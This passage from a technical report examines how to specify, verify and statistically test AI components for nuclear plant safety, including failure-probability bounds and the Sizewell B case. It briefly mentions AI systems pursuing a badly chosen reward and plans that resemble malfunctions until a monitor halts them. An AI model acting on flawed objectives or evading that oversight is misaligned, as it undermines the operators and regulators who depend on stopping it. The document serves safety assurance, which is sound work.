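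Adelard observes that a random number generator confined to the same range would also satisfy such a rule, so the owner still needs evidence that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment. Every permitted combination and sequence of outputs must also be safe. For example, a controller that swung between its two limits every second would satisfy the rule but wear out the valve.

Forbidding outputs hardly works for the anomaly detector. The detector has two outputs, an alarm and no alarm, and engineers cannot forbid either outright. Giving no alarm is wrong only when the plant is behaving abnormally, and nobody could define abnormal behaviour. Forbidding outputs is useful where people can recognise a dangerous output from the output itself and a few simple readings.

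### Specifying how often it must be right

Another approach is to require a level of performance over a defined operating range. Adelard recommends this because no AI component is right on every input, so none can meet an absolute requirement. The owner of an inspection tool might require it to find 99 per cent of cracks deeper than 5 millimetres and 90 per cent of shallower ones, with no more than one false alarm per 50 images.

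An average can hide poor performance in rare situations, such as a loss of feedwater after an earthquake. The figures below are illustrative and describe an anomaly detector.

| Situation | Share of inputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors healthy | 98% | 99.9% |
| One sensor faulty | 2% | 55% |
| Overall | 100% | 99.0% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy for a detector that does little better than chance when a sensor fails. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating performance separately for each situation and giving each component an "assume-guarantee contract", a guarantee that applies only while stated assumptions hold. The detector's contract might guarantee 99.9 per cent accuracy provided every sensor is healthy. Another component would then have to establish that the sensors are healthy, and its guarantee could serve as the evidence. Developers can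 collect the performance statistics in shadow mode, in which the component runs on real data but cannot affect the system.

This is the best of the replies for most plant uses, but it does not remove the need to define correct behaviour. To count correct outputs, somebody has to decide what the right output was in each case. Inspectors can do that for a crack by cutting the metal open and measuring it. For abnormal behaviour they would be relying on the same unwritten judgement as before, though only for a sample of cases. (Whether anyone can afford enough tests to establish a very low failure rate is a separate problem.)

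### Licensing a network like an operator

Nobody has a complete specification of a good reactor operator either. Regulators license operators after training, a written examination and a practical test, and require regular requalification. A network could in principle go through a similar process. ONR's 2021 study explored this "machines as people" view by asking how Britain's human-factors principles would apply to highly autonomous systems. Many applied in theory, such as the duties to demonstrate competence and fitness for a task. But the study called the exercise speculative and suggested that engineering principles might be more appropriate.

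Examining a network as if it were a human operator has some advantages. Examiners can test it on a million simulated accidents, and if its weights are frozen, it will later respond exactly as it did in the examination. But they can infer much less from a pass. They can test a person on a few dozen scenarios because they know a lot about people. An operator who handles a leak at 80 per cent power will almost certainly handle the same leak at 81, but a network might not. The 2021 study illustrates this with a classifier that passes every test despite having two defects between the test points. Examiners can also ask a human candidate to justify a decision. Finally, all copies of a network make the same mistake, whereas mistakes vary between operators.

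Even a network that deserved a licence would get only limited responsibility. Under the British principles, designers should minimise dependence on human action and require none within 30 minutes of a fast-acting fault. By the same logic, a network licensed like an operator should be backed by automatic protection. This arrangement might suit the emergency adviser, but it does not support putting a network inside the protection system.

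### Data in place of a specification

In practice, the training data, the labelled test set and the declared operating range together serve as a specification. Adelard, like TR 5469, treats the training data as the specification itself.

Training data specifies a network's behaviour by example. A written rule covers every input, whereas examples fix the right answer only for the inputs they contain, and many different networks can fit the same examples. Just changing the order in which a training program receives the data can significantly alter the result. Two networks might therefore match the training data equally well but disagree about a new vibration recording, and the data would not determine which was right.

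A network can also learn the wrong thing from its examples. Adelard describes how a network meant to find anomalies in X-rays could learn to recognise the hospital name printed on the image, because most of the positive cases came from that hospital. The proportion of each kind of example also matters. Leaks are rare, so Adelard suggests that developers of a leak detector include a higher proportion of them in the training data than occurs in real operation, which generally makes the detector more likely to raise an alarm. A developer who chooses between 10 and 50 per cent leaks is partly deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed leak. In a conventional project, that decision would appear in the requirements, where a safety engineer could dispute it.

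Examples of real faults are often scarce. ONR's sandbox report notes that high manufacturing quality leaves few defects for training a network to inspect components. Developers can simulate the missing cases, but every simulator simplifies reality, and developers cannot easily predict how a small inaccuracy will affect the trained network.

The test set also has gaps. Developers often create it by setting aside part of the data they collected for training, so if nobody recorded a pump in winter, both the training and test sets lack winter data and the test results still look fine. Labels can mislead too. The bearing detector in the first section was trained on recordings labelled by whether the bearing failed soon afterwards. If technicians heard a noisy bearing and replaced it before it failed, its recording was labelled "healthy" even though it contained the sound the detector should recognise.

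A declared operating range is meant to limit the damage from such gaps by stating where the component should work. Adelard wants it to cover the distribution of inputs and the context of use as well as the limits on each reading. Limits alone allow too many combinations of readings. For example, a range of 20 to 330 °C and 1 to 165 bar includes 330 °C at 1 bar, where the reactor's coolant would be steam. A network trained on normal operation would never have received that combination, but a broken sensor or a large leak could produce it.

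### Inputs unlike the training data

The 330 °C reading at 1 bar is an out-of-distribution input, which raises a specification problem before an accuracy problem. If the examples are the specification, it does not cover inputs unlike them, so the network's output for such an input is neither right nor wrong, although the plant still needs a right answer. Ordinary specifications handle this with a default, such as treating a channel that gives an impossible reading as failed. A network without such a default still produces an ordinary-looking answer, perhaps with a high confidence score. Adelard warns against treating those scores as probabilities.

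Developers could add a default that hands control to an operator whenever an input is unlike the training data, but they would then have to define "unlike". Automatic detectors of such inputs are trained on the same data as the network, so they have many of the same assurance problems, and Adelard advises against relying on them heavily. It is simpler to narrow the declared range to conditions that conventional equipment can check, such as steady operation above 90 per cent power with every sensor healthy, but this excludes most accidents, when operators might want the help most.

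### When people disagree about whether it failed

A pump fails when it does not deliver water, but failure is harder to define for AI. Adelard regards even the idea of an internal fault as contestable, because nobody designed the individual weights, and uses "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent. It describes AI failures in medical terms. A pathology is an unwanted kind of behaviour, its causes lie in the algorithm, the data or the software, and its symptoms are whatever people or equipment can observe. The causes and symptoms in this table are illustrative.

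| Pathology | Possible cause | Possible symptom in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A language model learned to produce likely text | An adviser cites a procedure that does not exist |
| Confirmation bias | Few training examples in which later evidence overturns a diagnosis | An adviser repeats its first diagnosis as the readings change |
| Bias towards an irrelevant feature | Most images of cracks came from one camera | An inspection tool misses cracks in images from other cameras |
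| Data drift | Sensors have aged since training | The number of alarms slowly changes |

Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. A classifier, for example, does not hallucinate but can be consistently biased. The framework gives hazard analysts something to look for when they have no complete list of failures, although Adelard says researchers still need to build a broad catalogue. It is less useful for pathologies that have no visible symptom. An AI adviser that cites a real procedure for the wrong accident may look just like one that is working properly.

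An AI can also behave unexpectedly without any failure of the network. It may have followed requirements that were wrong, as a system trained on a badly chosen reward often does, or it may have met sound requirements in a way that nobody anticipated. Adelard points out that the opening moves of a good but unconventional plan can look so much like a malfunction that an operator or a monitor stops it.

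These ambiguities affect the numbers in a risk analysis. Suppose engineers test the network that starts emergency feedwater on 100 simulated demands. In two of them, it plainly fails to act. In another eight, the normal supply falls only partly, the network does nothing, and the engineers disagree about whether it should have started the pumps. Its failure probability is 0.02 if they count only the plain failures and 0.1 if they count all ten. In the earlier feedwater example, 0.02 put the increase in core damage frequency just inside the NRC's lowest band, and 0.1 put it well into the next one. More tests would not settle which figure to use, because the engineers disagree about what counts as a failure.

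ONR found that narrow models, which do one task and learn from labelled examples, can be easier to deal with. A person can examine the radiograph given to a network and judge whether it contains a defect, which is much easier than validating a general-purpose generative model.

### What can be proved about a network

Although nobody can verify a network against a complete specification that does not exist, mathematicians can prove particular properties of it. The most common is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For an input x and a tolerance ε, a verifier tries to prove that

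class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Testing cannot establish this, because there are far too many values of x′ to try. A verifier instead calculates limits on the output for the whole region at once. Take a tiny network that raises an alarm if y is above 0.7:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the scaled reading x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Subtracting the extremes puts y between 0.6 and 1.4, which does not prove that the alarm will sound. But both hidden values are always positive here, so y equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), or 2x₂. This puts y between 0.8 and 1.2, so the alarm always sounds. Subtracting the extremes gave too wide a range because it treated h₁ and h₂ as independent, when both depend on the same readings.

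More exact methods track such links, but they must consider whether each max(0, …) unit is on or off. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases in the worst case. Practical tools save work by ruling out large groups of cases at once.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of benchmark problems. Over the years, the competition's networks have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A network that reads a few dozen plant sensors could be close to the smallest of these in size, so size alone need not rule out formal verification.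 For the large image networks, proofs typically cover something narrow, such as slight changes to one photograph. Language models raise a further difficulty because a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", can reverse its meaning.

Robustness is also different from correctness. A network that never trips the reactor is perfectly robust, because no change in input alters its output, but it is wrong whenever a trip is needed. Near the trip limit, a small change in pressure should change the output.

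Monotonicity can be more valuable. Suppose developers prove that a network's trip signal never weakens as pressure or temperature rises. If the network trips in one test at 160 bar and 330 °C, it must also trip whenever both are at least that high and the other readings are the same. A single test then covers a whole region, an inference engineers routinely make for conventional code. Developers can build the property in, for example by forbidding negative weights on the relevant paths. However, falling pressure can mean a leak, so a network that must respond to both high and low pressure cannot have this property over its whole range.

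Physical laws provide other partial checks. In a learned model of a steam generator, the water flowing in must equal the steam and water flowing out plus any increase in what is stored. Any output that breaks this rule is wrong, though an output can obey it and still be wrong. Engineers can also prove that the ordinary code running a network never produces an invalid number. The 2021 ONR study cites a robot in which an invalid number could have caused uncontrolled acceleration.

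### Explanations and a study of reactor knowledge

Explanation methods contribute mainly to validation. If an assessor finds that the X-ray network depends on the corner of the image that contains the hospital's name, then the data specified the wrong task. Widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate which inputs most affected an output, but do not show how the model calculated it.

ONR's 2021 study distinguished three levels of understanding that a plant might need. At the lowest level, staff know how reliable the AI product is and broadly how it works. At the next, they also know the scope of the training data and the general reasons for decisions. At the highest, they can examine individual decisions in detail, though according to the study, most commercial products do not allow this. Five years later, Adelard concluded that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced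 a particular output, although simpler models such as decision trees are easier to follow.

Mechanistic interpretability attempts to do better by examining a network's internal calculations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) applies it to a language model adapted to boiling-water reactors. Lee used GPT-4o to write 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents on accident management, simulators and plant systems. Lee then used four-fifths of them to fine-tune Gemma-3-1b-it, a small Google model with about a billion weights, by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them, and kept the rest for testing.

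Lee then picked six of the neurons in the final processing layer whose average activity had changed most during fine-tuning. If the answers get worse when a neuron is "silenced" by setting its output to zero, that is evidence that the neuron mattered. Lee measured answer quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's short word sequences match those of a reference answer.

| Model | Average BLEU |
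|---|---|
| Original | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuned, neuron 1066 silenced | 0.147 |
| Fine-tuned, neuron 560 silenced | 0.152 |
| Fine-tuned, all six silenced | 0.139 |

Silencing all six neurons produced a statistically significant fall, as did silencing either of the two whose activity had risen most. Lee concluded that a circuit of neurons acting together holds the reactor expertise, and assigned roles to its members. Neuron 176, for instance, supposedly represents the logic of switching between sets of emergency procedures. Lee suggested that plants could record the normal activity of such circuits when they qualify a model and watch for deviations once it is in service.

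The results support a weaker conclusion, because silencing the six neurons removed only about 9 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning (0.011 of 0.123). Lee does not report silencing six randomly chosen neurons, which might have lowered the score as much. The evidence for the neurons' roles also comes from only a handful of answers.

BLEU is also a poor measure of safety because, as Lee acknowledges, it does not measure factual accuracy. With all six neurons silenced, the model's output was that a station blackout is a loss of power and that the reactor will shut down, which is incomplete but not false. Fine-tuning shortened the average answer from 71 words to 23, and since extra words that don't match the reference lower the BLEU score, some of the original improvement may have come from a change of style.

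The intervention is still a sound idea, because switching a neuron off gives better evidence that it matters than a correlation would. But Lee's proposed monitoring would require another specification that nobody has written, stating which patterns of activity are acceptable when the model faces an accident not covered by its training data.

### Retraining and drift

Evidence about a network applies only to the weights tested and the mix of inputs used. Retraining changes the weights, and a lower overall error rate can hide new errors. Suppose the old bearing detector misclassified ten of 1,000 test recordings and the new version misclassifies eight. If only two of those eight are among the original ten, the new version has corrected eight errors and introduced six. Plant staff who had learned to work around the old errors would be unfamiliar with the six new ones.

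Adelard therefore expects that any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process will probably require complete revalidation. ONR's sandbox report says that not every change needs this, and proposes an impact assessment to decide which do. The two positions are easier to reconcile because ONR is also considering changes around the network, such as planned maintenance. If technicians replace a vibration sensor without changing the network's weights, engineers may be able to show that the new sensor's readings match the old one's, but they have no comparable shortcut when the weights change.

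Drift can make the evidence out of date even when nobody changes the network. In the earlier table, the anomaly detector was 99.0 per cent accurate when 2 per cent of its inputs came with a faulty sensor. If the sensors age and that share rises to 10 per cent, its overall accuracy falls to 95.4 per cent and its errors more than quadruple, although its accuracy with and without a faulty sensor has not changed. Faulty sensors can affect conventional software too, but its specification does not usually depend on how often each input occurs.

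Developers can prepare for drift by training on a wider range of conditions, but Adelard notes that this may reduce accuracy in conditions that are common today. Otherwise, the owner of an ageing plant can either keep the network, though its test results become less relevant, or retrain it and repeat the tests.

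## What testing and operating experience can show about failure rates

To decide whether to retrain an ageing network, or whether the retrained version is good enough, an owner needs to know how often each version fails. CNSC, ONR and NRC write in their 2024 paper that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" and that this makes it difficult to trust AI with a function at any level of integrity.

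A safety assessment needs a justified upper limit on how often a neural network will fail in the plant, which is harder to get than a count of its mistakes on 1,000 test recordings. British nuclear engineers already derive such limits for some conventional software through statistical testing, which checks only whether the software responds correctly, without examining its internal workings. The same arithmetic works for a neural network, but its assumptions are much harder to satisfy.

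### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a trip system fails on a fraction p of demands, and testers give it n simulated demands chosen at random. It handles each one correctly with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, the system has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 demands without failing, so a clean run of 1,000 is weak evidence that it is any better than that. Testers need a run so long that a system this bad would rarely complete it. If α is the largest chance of a wrong pass they will accept (0.05 for 95 per cent confidence), then:

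(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on pfd | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If one failure occurs in the run, the number of demands needed to support a limit of 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence rises to about 4,740.

A limit on the failure rate means little without its confidence level, because the same tests support different limits at different confidence levels. In *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, Littlewood (2007) points out that a failure-free run long enough to support a limit of 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence also supports 0.0005 at 90 per cent and 0.00015 at 50 per cent. Confidence of 95 per cent means that a system worse than the limit would pass the tests at most one time in twenty. It does not mean a 95 per cent chance that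 the limit is true, because that chance also depends on what the assessor knew before the tests.

If a continuously running system has a constant failure rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 0.05 at t ≈ 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. For the weakest continuous limit in IEC 61508, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, that is 300,000 hours, or 34 years. For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, it is 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand copies running in parallel 342 years.

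Two papers published in 1993 made this a standard objection to extreme reliability claims. According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Butler and Finelli of NASA investigated the limits of what testing could justify, and Littlewood and Strigini reached similar results for testing combined with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if assessors start with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After ten years without failure, the chance of ten more is one half, and a 90 per cent chance would require 90 years without failure.

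The problem is more manageable for protection systems because plants rarely call on them. If each test takes a minute, 2,995 tests take about 50 hours and 29,956 take about three weeks.

### Statistical testing in British plants

EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, uses these tests on purchased devices. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes their requirements. Testers must draw the demands at random from an operational profile, a model of what the device will face in service. No test may influence another, and testers need an "oracle" that recognises every failure. The device must not change, since the result applies only to the version tested.

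One EDF case involved an alarm that should sound when mechanical strain changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. Testers ran more than 3,000 randomised strain patterns, each about a minute long, through the detector. It missed some changes just beyond the alarm threshold because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds. At the threshold rate, strain changes by only about 43 units in 5 seconds, too little to trigger the alarm. Engineers reconfigured the detector, and it passed a fresh set of tests.

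Such tests can be slow and expensive even for modest claims. A campaign on motor protection relays cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of pandemic restrictions. It demonstrated a pfd below 0.01.

Kuball distinguishes this method from tests that target particular concerns, such as edge cases. Targeted tests may find more faults, but they cannot be used to estimate the pfd because they are not a random sample of demands. The same is true of tests in which AI developers search for inputs that fool a network.

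#### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B reactor has a computerised primary protection system and a hard-wired secondary one. In October 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the primary system's software operate until the plant's owner had made an acceptable safety case. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*, describe a test programme planned for later that year on a representative set of the equipment. In a letter reported by The Independent, a professional society's task force still called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and suggested upgrading the secondary system.

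Littlewood records how the claims changed:

| | Required at first | Finally accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised primary system | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Hard-wired secondary system | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both fail, if independent | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

The evidence for the primary system included testing, extensive analysis of the code and the quality of its development, but the regulators were not confident enough in the figure of 10⁻⁴. They licensed the plant after assessors judged the secondary system to be ten times better than they had thought. The combined figure of 10⁻⁷ also depends on the two systems failing independently. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the standard bound that, when nobody has shown independence, the probability of both systems failing is no more than the smaller of their two failure probabilities. For Sizewell B that bound would be 10⁻⁴. The difference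 in technology between the two systems was therefore an essential part of the argument.

By 2007 nobody had reported a software failure in operation at Sizewell B. That is reassuring, but it proves little about whether the probability of failure on demand is as low as 10⁻³. If the reactor had tripped once a year since it opened in 1995, 12 demands without a failure would not support an upper limit lower than 0.22.

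Plans for Hinkley Point C were more ambitious. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes a 2017 proposal to run 50,000 tests on the final software release, for 99 per cent confidence. If the software passed every test, the formula would support a pfd of about 0.00009.

### The assumptions that trained networks strain

A random sample of 2,995 demands is as informative about a network with a billion weights as about a relay, because the formula does not depend on the number of internal states. In the same way, a poll of 1,000 voters works as well in a large country as in a small one. Networks are also easy to test, since developers can run thousands of copies at once. CNSC, ONR and NRC argue that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance, because the number of internal states multiplies.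 The problem with complexity is instead that it makes the assumptions behind the sample harder to defend.

#### Independent demands

A developer may have 3,000 vibration recordings from only ten failing pumps. If the network recognises one recording from a pump, it will probably recognise the others, so the evidence may be closer to ten tests than to 3,000. Ten tests without a failure support an upper limit of only 0.26 on the probability of failure.

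*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative confidence levels without assuming that tests are independent. Assessors must instead state how strongly they believe that the outcomes of successive demands are correlated, which requires some understanding of how the network fails.

#### A realistic profile

EDF could describe the strain detector's inputs with a few kinds of ramp. A network that reads 200 sensors may respond to noise, drift and small timing differences that a plant simulator leaves out. Suppose that a share u of real demands differ from anything in the tests, and that nobody knows how the network handles them. If testing limits its failure probability on familiar demands to p, the overall limit is:

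(1 − u)·p + u

With p = 0.001 and u = 0.01, this is about 0.011. A million more simulated demands would not bring it below 0.01, because the tests would still not cover the unknown 1 per cent.

Conventional software has the same gap in principle. But engineers can often see from its code that it ignores an untested detail, which is hard to see from a neural network's weights.

#### A correct judge

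For a controller that relieves steam pressure, EDF used the old controller and a mathematical model as the oracle. The emergency adviser has no equivalent oracle, because experts may disagree about what advice is correct.

When the test oracle may be unreliable, a long run of clean tests can lower confidence in the software. Littlewood describes a model in which an assessor starts out 99.6 per cent confident that a pfd is below 0.001, but only 66.8 per cent confident after more than 17,000 clean tests. Confidence falls because a clean run can mean that the oracle cannot recognise failures, and the assessor believes that bad oracles and bad software tend to occur together, perhaps because both come from the same faulty specification. Littlewood was unsure whether this would happen in practice. For AI, it seems most plausible when developers use one language model to grade another, since both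 may have learned the same error.

### Retraining and repeated attempts

ONR expects independent confidence-building work on the final version of the software, after production has ended, but a network that keeps learning in service has no final version.

Some of the evidence for a network can still be used after it is retrained offline. If the old version's pfd is p and the two versions give different outputs on a fraction d of demands, the new version's pfd cannot exceed p + d. Testers can measure d without an oracle, because they only have to compare outputs. But the resulting limit is often loose. The two bearing detectors in the previous section made ten and eight errors on 1,000 recordings and shared only two, so they disagreed on 14. If the second were a retrained version of the first, this method would limit its pfd to 0.024, three times its actual error rate of 0.008. To support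 a pfd near 0.0001 for a new version, the two versions would have to agree almost perfectly, and testers would need tens of thousands of demands to show that they do.

Rerunning the full test is usually better, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose developers retrain a network 20 times, and every version has a pfd of exactly 0.001 but fails on different demands. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Developers who report only the successful run would claim 95 per cent confidence for a network no better than the other 19.

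When engineers fix a fault and start again, they must decide whether to count the earlier run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites Littlewood and Wright's 1997 finding that it is more conservative to count the failure and the earlier successes, and assume the fix did not change reliability, than to ignore the old run. That assumption would be pessimistic for the strain detector, because engineers understood the rounding problem and could see that the new settings avoided it. It may be too optimistic for a retrained network, which may have new errors.

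### How doubt limits a claim

An assessor may have good evidence for a low pfd and still suspect that something in the argument is wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated how much this matters. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a system's pfd is below 0.0001 and can say nothing about the other 1 per cent. In the worst case the pfd is exactly 0.0001 if the claim is right, and 1 if it is wrong. With doubt x and claimed limit y, the expected pfd is then:

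(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy

Here that is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101, which is about a hundred times the claimed limit. The expected pfd is the figure that matters in a PRA because core damage frequency rises linearly with p.

| Claimed limit | Confidence in it | Highest expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 0.0101 |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 0.0100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.91% | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 99.99% | 0.0011 |

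Making the claim a hundred times stronger, as in the second row, hardly changes the result. The weaker claim in the last row gives a much lower expected pfd because the assessor is more confident in it. The third row fits the informal reasoning at Sizewell B, where regulators with some confidence in 10⁻⁴ accepted 10⁻³. By this calculation, they would have needed 99.91 per cent confidence in 10⁻⁴ to support 10⁻³. For a requirement of 10⁻⁵, assessors would need more than 99.999 per cent confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would credibly claim that much.

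They also had twelve specialists assess a nuclear safety function to test how experts judge such systems. Three were so doubtful that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were together about 90 per cent confident that it reached SIL 2 or better, yet their average pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1, because a small chance of a very bad system raised the average. They suggest reducing a claim by perhaps two SILs when it depends mostly on expert judgement and compliance with a process.

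#### Fallback claims

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses a worst plausible probability of failure for cases where the argument for a system is wrong, because assuming that the system would then fail every time may seem absurd. For an aircraft function with a claimed limit of 10⁻⁹, 99 per cent confidence in that claim and a worst plausible value of 10⁻³, the expected probability of failure is about 10⁻⁵, which is still ten thousand times the claimed limit.

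Assessors also need separate evidence of how high the pfd could be if the main claim is wrong. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that fallback arguments for even modest levels of safety can improve the bounds during early operation. Suppose the assessor in the first row of the table is certain that the pfd is no worse than 0.02, even if the main claim is wrong. The expected pfd then falls from 0.0101 to 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.0003. The owner of an AI component might therefore gain more from separately establishing a modest limit than from refining the main claim. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) notes that safety analyses often already contain material for such fallback claims, which would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

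### Cautious updating from experience

Successful operation should reduce doubt, but how much it does so depends on what assessors believed beforehand. In ordinary Bayesian inference, they must assign a probability to every possible pfd, and few people have opinions that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only one or two beliefs, such as 99 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 0.0001. It then finds the least favourable probability distribution consistent with those beliefs and updates it on the evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed this approach in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011).

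The worst case changes as evidence accumulates. Before any demands, it is a system that always fails, but one success rules that out. After 100 successes, the most damaging possibility is a pfd of around 0.01, which is bad enough to matter and still low enough to have survived. For the assessor with 99 per cent confidence in 0.0001 and no fallback claim, the method gives these results:

| Failure-free demands | Highest expected pfd |
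|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00010 |

Ten successes remove most of the effect of the doubt, far fewer than the 29,956 needed to establish 0.0001 by testing alone. Ten are enough mainly because the prior confidence is high, and assessors with less confidence need more. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, assessors who are 80 per cent confident in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ need 1,000 accident-free demands before they can believe an expected pfd of 10⁻⁴.

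The exact form of the prior beliefs also matters. In one example, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* finds that 46,861, 49,322 or 51,882 failure-free demands are needed, depending on the constraints placed on those beliefs. These numbers are close to the 46,050 in the first table of this section, so the method does not reduce the testing needed when assessors' prior beliefs are weak.

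#### Where the prior confidence comes from

Strong prior evidence can make a limited record of failure-free operation useful for prediction. Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, explains aircraft certification with a model in which assessors are more than 90 per cent confident that the software has no faults. They can then make useful predictions if past failure-free operation exceeds about a tenth of the future operation they want to cover. Justifying 100 million flight hours would still require 10 million failure-free hours. But a new aircraft type enters service with only a few planes, so flight tests can support predictions for the first six months, and experience from those months can support predictions for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

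Assessors cannot start from the same belief about a trained network, because nobody expects it to be free of errors. They could start from a weaker belief, such as 95 per cent confidence in a pfd below 0.01, but they would need evidence for it other than the tests they are about to run. For conventional software, part of that evidence comes from code review and the development process, which reveal little about learned behaviour. Assessors could also use a record of how often similar claims have been wrong, and by how much. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators collect such figures, but nuclear plants have too little experience with AI in safety functions to supply them.

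Real demands are also scarce. If each of the 94 US reactors tripped once a year and all used the same frozen network, the fleet would need 32 years to accumulate 2,995 demands. The network in the feedwater example would act only when a plant lost feedwater, once in 20 years per reactor, so the fleet would need more than 600 years. Simulated demands are plentiful, but they cannot rule out an error in the simulator. If the 1 per cent doubt is about the simulator, only real demands can produce the fall in the table above.

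Cautious deployment can still be worthwhile. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional SIL and raising it after a period of operation. Running a network in shadow mode during that period would produce useful statistics on common tasks but very little information about rare accidents.

### Estimating the failure rates of classifiers

Researchers have tried to make these estimates for machine learning. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared the best image classifiers of the time with safety integrity levels (SILs). Even when allowed five guesses per image, the classifiers failed more than once in a hundred uses, which is at best SIL 1. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to make only one error per thousand hours. Models have improved greatly since then, but higher benchmark accuracy does not show how often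 a model will fail on a particular plant's inputs.

Lohn's other experiment is more relevant today. He distorted 1,000 images in ten ways, including blur, noise and darkness, at ten strengths each, and gave them to five networks that had not been trained for such distortions. Accuracy generally fell as the distortions grew stronger, rather than collapsing as soon as the images differed from the training data. He found a similar pattern in published speech-recognition results, where the system misrecognised 3 to 13 per cent of words in clear read speech and 22 to 43 per cent in noisy speech. Human listeners also did much worse on the noisy speech.

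If performance declines smoothly, engineers can measure it at several distances from the training data. Lohn proposed combining those measurements with estimates of how often each distance occurs in service. An illustrative calculation shows what this would involve:

| Inputs | Share of demands | Failure probability | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 98.9% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
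| Somewhat different | 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Very different | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0012 |

If very different inputs make up 1 per cent of demands instead of 0.1 per cent, the total rises to about 0.006. The result depends heavily on the share that engineers know least about. Engineers can generate only the distortions they have thought of, and performance that declines smoothly under blur may not do so when two sensors fail in an unfamiliar combination.

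Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a finer-grained method in 2021. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate from operating data how likely an input is to fall in each cell, and use robustness tests to estimate how likely the network is to misclassify an input there. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cell and adding the results gives an overall probability of misclassification. The operating data account for how often fragile inputs occur, which robustness tests alone do not measure. But dividing the readings of ten sensors into 20 ranges each produces about ten trillion cells, so nearly all of them would contain no operating data. Engineers can compress the inputs first, but the estimate then depends on the quality of the compression. The method also assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer, which may not hold near a trip limit.

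More recent work keeps the same basic assumptions. *R-BED* applies the counts of 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials to AI systems and states that they assume independent trials from the operating distribution. It also warns that "a bound is not a measurement". Adelard's March 2026 route map lists a better understanding of the limits of AI testing among its research priorities and recommends considering other assurance approaches.

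The regulators' statement is therefore too sweeping as written. For a frozen network that looks for cracks, an owner can take a random sample of cracked components from the plant, cut them open to establish the right answers, and calculate a defensible upper limit on the network's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Supporting a pfd of 0.01 would require testing 299 cracks with no misses, or more if the network misses some. This method quantifies the failure probability of an AI component, but only for a narrow task and a modest claim, and only while the plant components and cameras stay much the same.

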